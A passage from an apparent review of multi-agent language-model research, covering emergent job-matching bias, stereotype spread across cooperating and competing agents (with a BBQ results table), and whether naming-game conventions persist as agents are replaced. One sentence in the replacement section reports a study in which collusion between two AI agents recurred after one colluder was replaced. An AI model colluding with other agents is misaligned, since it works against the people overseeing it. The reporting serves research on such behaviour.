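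The design separates one kind of inherited bias from new bias. Within a single run, some workers became almost exclusively associated with one job. Averaged over all runs, every worker's number was linked to every job about equally, so the models showed no consistent bias toward matching, say, worker 3 with a particular job. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with names, ages and descriptions, the links no longer averaged out. A 28-year-old man with glasses scored 0.52 out of 1 for data scientist, though his description included no qualifications.

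The tendency to sort people at all may still come from training. People often write as if each person suits a certain kind of work and a few successes reveal which kind. The workers in the numbered runs also have no group labels. Each number belongs to one agent, so the agents form individual reputations, whereas the market decider had expectations about the wood group. In the hiring experiments by Wu and colleagues, models sorted invented groups into different jobs, which is closer to a group stereotype, but the applicants did not interact.

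### Stereotypes the models already had

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied human stereotypes that models learn in training. Agents answered questions for which a stereotype suggests an answer, but the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. They then saw one another's answers and reasons, and could change their own. The table shows the share of conversations on the BBQ benchmark that ended with no stereotyped answer when agents represented groups with conflicting interests.

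| | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86% | 50% | 36% |
| Four agents cooperating | 84% | 41% | 31% |
| Four agents debating | 78% | 44% | 33% |
| Four agents competing | 27% | 18% | 18% |

A conversation fails if any of the four agents gives a stereotyped answer, so a group has more chances to fail than a single agent. The small drop in score from one agent to four cooperating ones may therefore mean little. Group size can't explain the much lower scores under competition, which also involved four agents. Competing agents tended to defend their own stereotypes and make more extreme claims.

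Links that help a population agree can also help a stereotype spread. Among five cooperating GPT-4o mini agents, 82% of conversations ended without a stereotyped answer when every agent saw all the others' answers, compared with 87% when the agents formed a chain. Saab and Abdallah found a similar effect when they gave difficult exam questions to groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents. Mixing partners freely, instead of pairing similar agents, raised the share of groups that agreed on the right answer from 8% to 14% and the share that agreed on a wrong one from 18% to 28%. Average accuracy hardly changed.

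A stereotype that spreads in this way differs from the one in the trading task because the agents had it before they met. It does not predict how any of them will behave, and none of them has to conform to it.

### Replacing language-model agents

Few experiments have replaced language-model agents over time, although *Behavior is Not Enough* argues that what matters once such agents are in use is whether a population can keep desirable behaviour as its members change. The closest experiment is *Sticky Collusion* (2026), in which collusion between two GPT-6-Luna or Gemini agents recurred more often when researchers replaced one colluder than when they replaced both. Because that result concerns pairs, it provides little evidence about whether a whole population would keep a convention over several generations.

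The naming game shows a more limited kind of persistence, because no agent ever restarts with an empty memory. But each agent remembers only five meetings, so the group keeps using a letter even though its members soon lose every record of how they chose it.

A lone newcomer would probably conform almost at once. In a group that had settled on M, a new Llama 3.1 agent would choose M in its first meeting 50.8% of the time and then repeat it 99% of the time. If it chose Q, it would switch to M 95.1% of the time. The chance that it would play M in its second meeting is therefore

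0.508 × 0.990 + 0.492 × 0.951 = 0.97.

It would be harder to show that newcomers had learned the letter from their predecessors. Replacing every reinforcement-learning agent at once should erase a convention, but if all 24 Llama 3.1 agents were replaced at once with new copies that had empty records, the new agents might choose M again on their own, as all 40 groups that started that way did.

A fair test of whether agents pass on a convention needs one that a new group often wouldn't choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would suit this test, since 14 of its 40 groups settled on Q. If groups that started with Q still used it after all their agents had been gradually replaced, and did so much more often than new groups, the earlier agents must have passed it on.

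Newcomers may also run on a different model. Saab and Abdallah compared groups with different members, though they did not replace agents during a run. When agents with different preferences could meet, groups of only Qwen2.5 models kept a shared word to the end in all 12 runs. Groups with two TinyLlama agents in place of two Qwen agents did so in 9 of 12 runs. Groups with two Yi-1.5-6B agents instead never did, although Yi agents readily agree among themselves. In another mixed group, when Yi agents met a different model that used a different word, they adopted that word at most 3% of the time.

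A convention might therefore survive when more copies of the same model join, but break down when a designer switches some agents to a different model. Nearly all the naming-game results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Since even Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B behaved so differently, there is little reason to assume that newer models would keep a convention as the tested models did.
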